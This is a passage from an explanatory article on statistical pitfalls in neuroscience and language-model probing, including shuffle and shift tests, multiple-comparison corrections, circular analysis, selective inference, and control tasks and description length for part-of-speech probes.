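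Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes in four bursts of five, at times unrelated to position, and each burst fits within one of ten bins. The bursts behave like four spikes, so the cell averages 1.61 bits per spike. Even if all four bursts fall in different bins, it scores 1.32. Scattering the 20 spikes separately gives an average of 0.37 bits, and fewer than one scattering in a thousand would reach 1.32, so the test would almost always classify this cell as a place cell.

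A circular shift keeps the bursts together. Researchers slide the whole spike train against the animal's path by a random amount and move any spikes that run off the end back to the beginning. The shifted data still contain four bursts, so they score about as high as the real data, and the cell's score no longer stands out.

Sheintuch and colleagues found more place cells with random shuffles than with circular shifts. Some of the extra cells could be real place cells, because circular shifts can be too strict. If an animal ran laps of equal length, shifting the spikes by one lap would line them up with the place field again and produce a high null score. Real laps vary in length, which reduces this problem.

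### Nonsense correlations

Bursts last for seconds, but many signals in the brain drift over minutes or hours. Two signals that both drift can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The statistician Udny Yule called this a "nonsense correlation" in 1926.

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a cell that an electrode loses partway through an experiment. Suppose the electrode loses the cell after trial 100 of 200, and the experimenter happens to switch the more likely side of a stimulus from left to right after trial 90. The correlation between the cell's activity and the side is 0.90. This would be overwhelming evidence of a relation if the trials were independent, but they aren't, because each signal changes only once. When two signals each change once at random times, almost nine in ten pairs pass an ordinary significance test at the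 0.05 level.

Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the correlated ones in hand. For the correlation between two series of N time steps, it is approximately

N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρₓ(k) ρᵧ(k))

where ρ(k) is a series' correlation with itself k steps earlier, and the sum runs over all k from 1 upwards. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated series with 300 steps each. At every step, each series had a 10 percent chance of jumping to one of two states picked at random. Its correlation with itself is therefore 0.9ᵏ, and the formula gives 300/9.53, or about 31. Chance correlations are then about three times as large as a test for 300 independent observations assumes, and such a test usually rejected independence wrongly. If the drift lasts as long as the recording, as with the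 lost cell, even the effective sample size is hard to estimate.

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, demonstrated the problem in 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. Meijer averaged each neuron's firing rate over one-minute intervals and correlated it with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. The correlation was significant for 70.5 percent of the neurons, compared with 4.9 percent for a series of random numbers. After a strict correction for the number of neurons tested, 34.7 percent were still significant, because the correction assumes valid p-values and the p-values here were invalid.

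Shuffling the prices minute by minute still left 41.5 percent of neurons significant. Comparing each neuron with price series from other dates, which drift in the same way, reduced that to 5.6 percent. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the prices, far fewer neurons correlated with them.

### When circular shifts fail

A circular shift also has a weakness when signals drift. If a cell's firing rate rises during a session, moving the end of the recording to the beginning creates a sudden drop that the real data don't have. That drop alone may make the shifted series predict behavior less well than the real one.

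Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how much such flaws matter by simulating ten drifting neurons over 200 trials, along with unrelated behavior that either switched in blocks or drifted continuously. Ordinary regression found a significant relation in every one of 1,000 simulations of each type. Circular shifts also gave far too many false positives. Testing predictions on held-out blocks of trials still gave false positives in 54 percent of simulations with switching behavior and 92 percent with drifting behavior, because a slow trend can continue from the training data into the test data.

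A linear shift avoids the artificial jump. The researcher takes the middle segment of one series and compares it with the simultaneous segment of the other, then with segments up to N steps earlier or later. Nothing wraps around, although the method uses only part of the data. With N = 19 there are 39 positions, so a p-value of 1/39 might seem right if the unshifted score is the highest. But scores at neighboring shifts resemble each other, and Harris proved that only a limit of 1/(N + 1), or 1/20, is guaranteed:

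1. Take any 20 consecutive positions. At most one of them can have a score higher than all others within 19 steps on either side, because any two of the 20 are within 19 steps of each other.
2. If the series are unrelated and the shifted one is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't depend on the time since the start, every position is equally likely to have such a score.
3. The chance that the unshifted position has it is therefore at most 1/20.

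In the simulations with drifting neurons, this test gave false positives in less than 3 percent of cases. In Meijer's data, 4.2 percent of neurons remained significant under a linear shift.

The data aren't stationary if, say, all animals slow down towards the end of a session. Harris prefers tests that don't require stationarity. If the experimenter generated one of the series at random, such as the order of the blocks, a computer can generate new series by the same rule to form the null distribution. This rarely works for place cells, because an animal chooses its own path. Researchers can instead pair the neural activity of one session with the behavior of another, but they need at least five sessions to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

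### How many cells are place cells

The number of cells classified as place cells also depends on what the criterion requires. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* (Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) applied four published methods to the same eight recordings from four mice running along a two-meter virtual corridor.

| Method | What a place cell must do | Share of cells |
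|---|---|---|
| Information | carry more spatial information than 95% of its own shuffles | 47.0% |
| Peak | have a higher peak of activity than 99% of its own shuffles | 34.5% |
| Stability | have a similar activity map in both halves of the session, judged against other cells | 16.5% |
| Combination | be more active than baseline across a continuous stretch, and fire there on at least a fifth of the runs | 3.9% |

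Only 1.1 percent of the cells met the criteria of all four methods. The Information and Peak methods agreed on 28.7 percent of cells, compared with about 16 percent expected if their selections were independent. For the other pairs of methods, the overlap was not significantly greater than chance.

The different percentile thresholds may account for part of the gap between the first two methods. But many of the cells that these two accepted and the Stability method rejected had a place field that moved, appeared or disappeared during the session. A better null distribution cannot determine whether such cells count as place cells, because that depends on how the term is defined.

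### The INTENSE procedure

Researchers also look for kinds of cell other than place cells. *INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests every recorded neuron against every measured aspect of behavior. The paper applies it to 64 ten-minute recordings from the hippocampus of 16 mice, with 17 variables such as position, speed, head direction and contact with objects.

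For each pair of a neuron and a variable, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the mutual information between the fluorescent signal and the variable at delays from −2 to +2 seconds, and keep the delay with the highest value.
2. Shift the variable circularly by 100 random amounts. Drop the pair unless the real score is higher than all 100 shifted scores.
3. For the remaining pairs, use all the distinct shifts of the recording, between about 2,400 and 3,600, replacing those too close to the true alignment. At most four shifted scores may equal or exceed the real one.
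4. Fit a smooth curve to the shifted scores and require a p-value below 0.001.
5. Require the real score to exceed the average shifted score by more than 0.04 bits, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23.

A further filter removes most pairs in which the neuron is less active during the behavior. By default, INTENSE doesn't correct the p-value for the number of neurons or variables. Pospelov and colleagues argue that such a correction would make the result for a neuron depend on how many others the researchers recorded. The same relation could then pass in a session with few neurons and fail in one with many.

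The number of false findings grows with the number of tests. The search over delays adds more, because the procedure picks the best of 17 or 25 delays for the real data but doesn't repeat that search for the shifted data. The effect was measured by pairing the neural activity of one mouse with the behavior of another. With the delay fixed at zero, 1.8 pairs per 1,000 had a p-value below 0.001, nearly twice the nominal rate. The rate rose to 6.4 per 1,000 with the delay search.

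Requiring at least 0.04 bits lowered the rate to 0.6 per 1,000, so most of the protection against false findings came from the minimum effect size. At that rate, a session with 1,000 unrelated neurons and 17 variables would still produce about ten false pairs. In the actual recordings, Pospelov and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3 percent of the 9,598 accepted pairs were false.

About a quarter of the neurons were selective for at least one variable. INTENSE initially found 1,480 neurons selective for two or more, but a neuron selective for one variable can also look selective for a related one. For instance, a mouse that is running is also moving fast. After the researchers accounted for this overlap, partly with fixed rules about which variable takes priority, 868 neurons remained.

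A more traditional test of spatial information confirmed 60 percent of the place cells that INTENSE identified, and 94 percent of the 100 most significant ones. The choice of method therefore matters most for weakly tuned cells.

### Place cells in networks that do not navigate

The spatial information formula needs only an activity value and a position, so it also works for artificial neurons. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* applies it to units in a model of the hippocampus, where one might expect place cells. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, instead looked for place cells in networks designed to recognize objects in images.

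When neural networks were shown views from many positions in a simulated environment, numerous units resembled place cells, even in networks with random weights. Position could still be read from the remaining units after the ones that looked spatial were excluded.

A better shuffle would not have rejected these units, because their activity does depend on position. An animal's or camera's view changes with its position, so a unit that responds to some part of the view can be active mainly in one place. The usual criteria can show that a cell's activity is related to position, but not that the cell belongs to a system for navigation.

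## The dead salmon and other findings measured on the data that selected them

Analyzing a brain scan involves many more tests than analyzing a recording of individual cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity by measuring changes in blood oxygen in small blocks called voxels. One image can contain 130,000 of them. Researchers usually test each voxel separately for a relation to what the person in the scanner is doing, so at a threshold of p < 0.001, about 130 voxels would pass by chance.

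Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* by scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge each person's emotion. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with 12 seconds of rest. For each voxel, they tested whether the signal was stronger during the photographs than during rest.

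Bennett and colleagues searched 8,064 voxels, and 16 passed the threshold of 0.001. Several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. If the p-values were accurate, about eight voxels would pass by chance. The p-values may have been too low, because the analysis ignored correlations between successive images. The clustering doesn't make the result more credible, because researchers smooth fMRI images by averaging each voxel with its neighbors, which makes false positives appear side by side. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even after they relaxed the threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

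In a paper with the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 347 of 490 fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008, or 71 percent, had made such a correction. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the salmon study with changing how researchers think about correction. AI researchers have since named tests of neural networks after the salmon.

### Family-wise error and false discovery rate

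Suppose a researcher tests ten neurons for a response to German text. If none of them responds to German and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. This chance of one or more false positives is the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5 percent by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005.

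The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate whether or not the tests are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when neighboring voxels have nearly the same signal. Bennett and colleagues instead used a method that accounts for the smoothness of the image. A permutation test that keeps only the highest score from each shuffle also controls the family-wise error rate.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5 percent.

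1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Give each p-value a limit of 0.05 × rank / number of tests.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Accept that finding and all those ranked before it, including any above their own limits.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Estimated false share at this cutoff | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 / 1 = 1.0% | both methods |
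| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.04 / 2 = 2.0% | both methods |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.17 / 3 = 5.7% | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.19 / 4 = 4.8% | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.38 / 5 = 7.6% | neither |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.41 / 6 = 6.8% | neither |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | 2.1 / 7 = 30% | neither |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.040 | 4.5 / 8 = 56% | neither |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | 6.2 / 9 = 69% | neither |
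| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | 8.8 / 10 = 88% | neither |

Six neurons pass without correction, two with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth column shows why Benjamini–Hochberg stops at rank 4. With a cutoff of 0.019, ten neurons unrelated to the concept would produce 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 false findings on average. Four neurons pass, so the estimated false share is 0.19/4, or 4.8 percent. The procedure picks the highest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below 5 percent. It is guaranteed to keep the expected false share within that limit if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation. The limit applies to the list as a whole, and findings near the cutoff are more likely to be false than those at the top.

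Any voxel that passes the threshold in a dead fish is a false positive, so whenever a scan has findings, 100 percent of them are false. Keeping the false discovery rate at or below 5 percent therefore requires finding nothing in at least 95 percent of scans, as family-wise correction does. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, is more lenient than family-wise correction only when some effects are real. That leniency makes it useful for large searches, such as those through thousands of sparse features.

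### Correlations between brain and behavior

Correcting for the number of tests helps establish which voxels or neurons have any relation to a concept. It doesn't remove the bias from double dipping, so the scores of those that pass are still too high on average.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, became suspicious of this practice when they saw correlations as high as 0.96 between brain activity and personality. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

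observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues estimated that reliability is rarely above 0.8 for personality scales or 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect relation should therefore produce an observed correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), which they give as 0.74.

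They found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations of this kind and asked the authors how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had correlated every voxel's activity with the behavioral measure, selected the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. These analyses produced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74.

Vul and colleagues showed that this method can find strong correlations in noise. They simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels, and selected voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. With ten people, a correlation must exceed 0.7 to pass that threshold, so every selected voxel had to have a high correlation.

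Double dipping can also create false contrasts. One study reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men but −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the location because of its high correlation in men, which inflated the men's figure but not the women's.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the criticized studies, some of which Lieberman had co-written. They accepted that the correlations were biased but argued that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find where a correlation exists. Using the survey's data, they estimated that the bias inflated the correlations by only about 0.12. They also showed that noise rarely produces very high correlations in samples of typical size. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated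 and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate their results.

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that most of the studies had corrected properly for multiple tests and so had found real correlations. The dispute was mainly about how large those correlations were. The estimate of 0.12 came from comparing the biased correlations with independently measured ones, but the independent measurements may also be too high, because small studies rarely publish weak correlations. The studies averaged 18 people, but those that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged only 12.

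Vul and colleagues knew of only one study that had measured the inflation by reanalyzing its data. The correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, so the share of variance explained fell from 66 to 31 percent. One case can't establish the typical inflation, but it suggests that a correlation can be real and still explain less than half as much variance as reported.

### Circular analysis

Double dipping was common in other kinds of brain imaging too. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It found at least one such analysis in 57 papers (42 percent), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. It did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the biased result and the bias may be small.

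Their first example shows how researchers can make the mistake even when they keep separate test data. People in a scanner viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the data to choose voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90 percent accuracy, but it did equally well when random numbers replaced the data.

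Choosing the voxels without using the test data reduced accuracy on random numbers to chance. With the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object was still about 75 percent. The original analysis had therefore produced a false finding about the task and exaggerated a true one about the type of object.

The bias can affect comparisons other than the one used for selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located it by searching for voxels more active in A than in D, correcting properly for multiple tests. The search tended to select voxels in which noise had raised activity in A, so A also appeared stronger than B. This false difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations.

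Their main remedy is to select on one part of the data and measure on another, for example by selecting on odd-numbered scanning runs and measuring on even-numbered ones. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently by testing on each part in turn, but researchers must repeat the selection each time. They can also select by a criterion independent of the result, such as anatomy. Choosing voxels with high total activity in conditions A and B biases a test of the difference between them if A has more trials. The average for B is then noisier, so the selected voxels tend to have upward errors in B.

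*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) followed this approach. The researchers searched the whole brain in half of their data and found that one region's volume was related to social ideology, even after correcting for multiple tests. They preregistered this relationship as a prediction for the other half, and the prediction failed.

### A cell with no preference

Measurements of single cells are prone to the same bias, because selectivity indices often compare a cell's best stimulus with its worst. Suppose an experimenter presents eight stimuli five times each to a cell that fires 10 spikes on average for every stimulus, and the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean.

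1. The average of five trials has a standard deviation of √(10/5), or 1.41 spikes.
2. The highest and lowest of eight such averages are typically 1.42 standard deviations above and below the true mean, at about 12 and 8 spikes.
3. The index (max − min)/(max + min) is therefore about (12 − 8)/(12 + 8) = 0.20, although the true value is 0.

With 20 trials per stimulus, the average index would fall to 0.10. With five trials and a cell that averages only 2.5 spikes, the index would be about 0.40, so quieter cells look more selective. A permutation test would account for this bias, as it does for mutual information.

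The experimenter could remove the bias from the index itself by choosing the best and worst stimuli from three trials of each stimulus and calculating the index from the other two trials. For this cell, the result averages 0 but has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so it is more useful for averages over many cells than for any single cell. For a cell that really is selective, the result is slightly too low on average, because the experimenter will sometimes choose the wrong stimulus from only three trials.

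In *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) studied this bias in simulated cells modeled on the visual cortex, where many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. The usual orientation index is (preferred − orthogonal)/preferred, where "orthogonal" is the response at 90 degrees to the preferred angle. One simulated cell with no preference scored 0.58 after ten trials. In a larger set of simulations, cells with a measured index of 0.5 could have true values from about 0.1 to 0.8.

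They recommend a measure that uses the responses to all the angles:

1 − circular variance = |Σ R(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

Here R(θ) is the response at angle θ. The formula represents each response as an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the angle, so the arrows for orthogonal angles point in opposite directions. It then divides the length of the arrows' vector sum by the sum of their lengths. If a cell responds equally to all angles, the arrows sum to zero.

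If the eight stimuli in the earlier example were evenly spaced angles, this measure would average about 0.04 for the cell with no preference. Part of the improvement is only a difference of scale, since a cell whose response follows a cosine curve down to zero has an index of 1 on the older scale but 0.5 on this one. Doubling 0.04 to adjust for this gives 0.08, which is still less than half of the older measure's 0.20.

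Noise still keeps the new measure above zero, so Mazurek and colleagues test for significance differently. They calculate the summed arrow separately for each round of stimuli and use Hotelling's T² test, a two-dimensional version of the t-test, to check whether the average arrow differs from zero. Without a preference, arrows from different rounds point in random directions and tend to cancel.

*Enhancement and contextual modulation of visuospatial processing by thalamocollicular projections* (2023) still uses a version of the older index, while *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) combines a vector sum with a permutation test.

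### When the data cannot be split

In 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no published study that corrected for selection by modeling its effect on the results. Statisticians have since developed many such methods, which they call selective inference. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews them, including methods for cases where the data can't be split because each candidate was measured only once.

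In the simplest example, each candidate's score equals its true value plus random error, and the researcher reports the candidate with the highest score. In simulations with no signal, an ordinary 90 percent confidence interval contained the reported candidate's true value less than 1 percent of the time. With a strong signal, it did so 89 percent of the time, because the candidate with the highest true value nearly always had the highest score.

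One correction accounts for the fact that the winner had to score higher than the runner-up. Suppose the winner scores 4 and the random error has a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary 90 percent interval is 2.4 to 5.6. If the runner-up scored 1, the corrected interval is almost the same, at 2.3 to 5.6. But if the runner-up scored 3.9, the corrected interval is −26 to 4.4, so the winning score is almost no evidence of a high true value. This method also requires an explicit selection rule, so it can't help a researcher who browsed through neurons and picked an interesting one.

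Another approach, data thinning, divides each measurement into two parts. For a spike count, the researcher can assign each spike to one of two sets by tossing a coin. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the counts in the two sets are independent, so the researcher can choose the best and worst stimuli from one set and calculate the index from the other. This works even with a single trial per stimulus. But spike counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and then the two sets are correlated and some of the bias remains.

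A compromise is to add random noise before selecting, then compute the confidence interval from all the original data, correcting for the selection. This avoids extremely wide intervals, but each selection rule needs its own correction.

Neufeld and colleagues compared several methods on measurements of 1,000 genes in 1,999 blood cells of two known types. An algorithm sorted the cells into two groups by their gene activity, and the researchers then tested each gene for a difference between the groups. They couldn't set some cells aside for testing, because assigning those cells to groups would require the same gene data as the test. The uncorrected analysis found 800 genes at p < 0.01, while the corrected ones found between 644 and 714. When all the cells were of one type, the uncorrected p-values were far too low. Most corrected methods also gave p-values that were somewhat too low, probably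 because the data did not fully meet their assumptions.

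## Part-of-speech probes compared with random labels

Text is plentiful, so researchers can usually test a probe on text it wasn't trained on. But a probe can score well even on new text by learning the task itself, rather than by finding a concept the network has already computed. Part-of-speech probes are the best-studied example.

Researchers train a part-of-speech probe on sentences in which people have tagged every word with its part of speech. They run the sentences through a language model and record the activations at each word. A linear probe computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the activations, then predicts the tag with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

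In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict part-of-speech tags from ELMo, an early language model with 1,024 activations per word in each layer. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 45 tags. The linear probe was right for 97.2 percent of the words in new sentences. Some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself, which has about 46,000 weights. A popular alternative, which adds a hidden layer of 1,000 artificial neurons, has over a million.

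### Cover's count

With enough weights, a probe can fit meaningless labels. Suppose each of N inputs has d activations and is given one of two labels by a coin toss. A linear probe can fit the labels perfectly if a flat boundary separates the two groups. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labelings for which such a boundary exists. The count became well known from his 1965 journal article. It applies to boundaries that pass through the origin, when no d of the inputs are linearly dependent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count as follows, writing C(N, d) for the number of separable labelings.

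1. Take a separable labeling of N points and add a new point. If a separating boundary can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both of its possible labels work. Otherwise only one does.
2. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so both labels work for C(N, d − 1) of the labelings.
3. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1). A single point can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

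C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

Dividing by 2ᴺ, the number of possible labelings, gives the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 coin tosses. If N = 2d, this probability is exactly one half, because getting at most d − 1 heads is as likely as getting at most d − 1 tails, and exactly one of the two must happen.

Many language models have 768 activations per word in each layer. A linear probe on these activations can perfectly fit every labeling of 768 words and half of all random labelings of 1,536 words, or about 52 percent if the boundary need not pass through the origin. The share drops sharply around that point, from over 99.9 percent at 1,400 words to less than 0.01 percent at 1,700. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that some common probing datasets have only hundreds of examples, so perfect accuracy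 on the training data may not be evidence that the activations encode the labeled property.

Testing on new data removes this inflation, because the coin toss for a new word is independent of the earlier ones. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), for example, three-class probes on 13 language models had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels, but averaged 0.332 when trained on shuffled labels, about the same as guessing.

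### Random tags for whole words

Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. If "dog" is a noun throughout the training sentences, it is probably a noun in the test sentences too. A probe that can identify individual words from the activations can therefore memorize each word's tag and score well on the test sentences, even if the activations don't represent categories such as noun.

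Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorize labels. The labels in a control task are random, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing.

1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type, using the frequencies of the tags in real text. "Dog" might become a preposition.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the test sentences.
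4. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and test it on the new sentences.

Probe selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
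| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so most of the added capacity only helped the probe memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely lowered accuracy on real tags. Training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights also made probes more selective. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not make those with hidden layers more selective.

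Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. In its control task, each word type always points to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control task, so its probe selectivity was negative. A simpler probe had a probe selectivity of 6.6 points but scored only 89.0 percent on the real task. The activations may hold some information about grammar that the simpler probe cannot extract.

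Ranking ELMo's layers by probe selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. Earlier studies had found that the first layer was better for parts of speech, and the linear probe was also more accurate on that layer, with 97.2 percent compared with 96.6 percent on the second. But probe selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0 for the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain its higher accuracy.

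The reversal comes entirely from the second layer's score on the control task, which was 6 points lower. This suggests that the second layer makes words harder to identify, not that it represents parts of speech better. On the grammatical task, the ranking reversed for the probe with a hidden layer but not for the simpler probe.

Probe selectivity also does not measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorizing. A probe that can memorize 71 percent of random tags may not have memorized any real ones, since a general rule could have been easier to learn.

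### The data-processing objection

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and tags, and reject the question of whether a probe's accuracy is due to the network or the probe. Apart from sampling error, a probe can only underestimate the mutual information, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex.

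Under this definition, a perfect probe would measure a property of English and reveal nothing about the network. A language model computes its activations from the text, and computation cannot add information about parts of speech that the text lacks (the data-processing inequality). The activations almost certainly don't contain less information than the text either, because two different sentences are extremely unlikely to produce identical activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The amount of information is therefore the same for any network that keeps different sentences distinct.

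Networks can differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept measuring this as a reasonable aim but say that researchers need to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

They also object to control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous, as "love" is both a noun and a verb, but a control task gives each word only one tag. The best solution is therefore a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on them, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

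As an alternative baseline, Pimentel and colleagues used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They measured how much uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag remained with fastText and with the language model BERT. English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. FastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.23, so using context removed only another 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of 11 languages. It did better in all 11 on the harder task of naming the grammatical relation between two words, but the gain was at most 12 percent of the entropy.

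In Turkish, BERT's estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The probe must have missed some of the information in the activations, so even this method partly measures how easy that information is to extract.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily tags can be extracted from activations by how much the activations help compress the tags. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations for a text, but only the sender has the tags. The sender uses an online code to transmit the tags in blocks.

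1. Send the first 0.1 percent of the tags without compression. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
2. The sender and receiver both train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block. A tag to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction (p = 0.99) costs 0.01 bits and an unexpected tag (p = 0.01) costs 6.6 bits.
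4. Retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time, until all of the tags have arrived.

The description length is the total number of bits. It is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. A probe that has to memorize thousands of words one by one makes errors along the way that add many bits, even if its final accuracy is high. An alternative, the variational code, directly includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the description length. It produced similar results.

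Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

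At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Their code was longer in all ten probe designs tested, whereas accuracy was higher on random tags in some designs and on real tags in others. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy depended on the random seed used for training, but the order of their description lengths was stable.

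Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2, the opposite of probe selectivity, because Voita and Titov did not subtract the control task. The gap between random and real tags is 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, so subtracting would have put layer 2 first. The description length of the real tags is the more direct measure of how easily parts of speech can be extracted from each layer.

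### How many examples a comparison needs

Detecting small differences between probes also requires enough test data. Zhu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the examples that exactly one of two probes gets right. If only the first probe is right on *a* examples and only the second is right on *b*, the statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. They simulated how often the test would detect a difference with test sets of different sizes, and aimed for a detection rate of at least 80 percent.

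A test set of 256 examples was enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, where accuracy differed by about 13 points. Distinguishing BERT from simple word vectors on verb tense, where they differed by about 3 points, took more than 1,024 examples, and 4,096 were enough. Even 16,384 examples were too few to distinguish a linear probe from one with a hidden layer on a task where they differed by about 1 point. By a standard formula, detecting the 0.6-point difference between ELMo's layers takes about 13,000 test words if the two probes make unrelated errors, and fewer if their errors overlap.

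Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for the amount of training data, based on the number of possible probes, but they miscount the probes. A probe with 4,097 weights, each with 2³² possible values, can take (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ forms, whereas they count only 2³² × 4,097. For a margin of 5 percentage points, they get 40,000 training examples, while the correct count gives about 73 million. That is far more than probes need in practice, so the formula is of little use for planning, but the simulations don't depend on it.

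### Probing in 2025 and 2026

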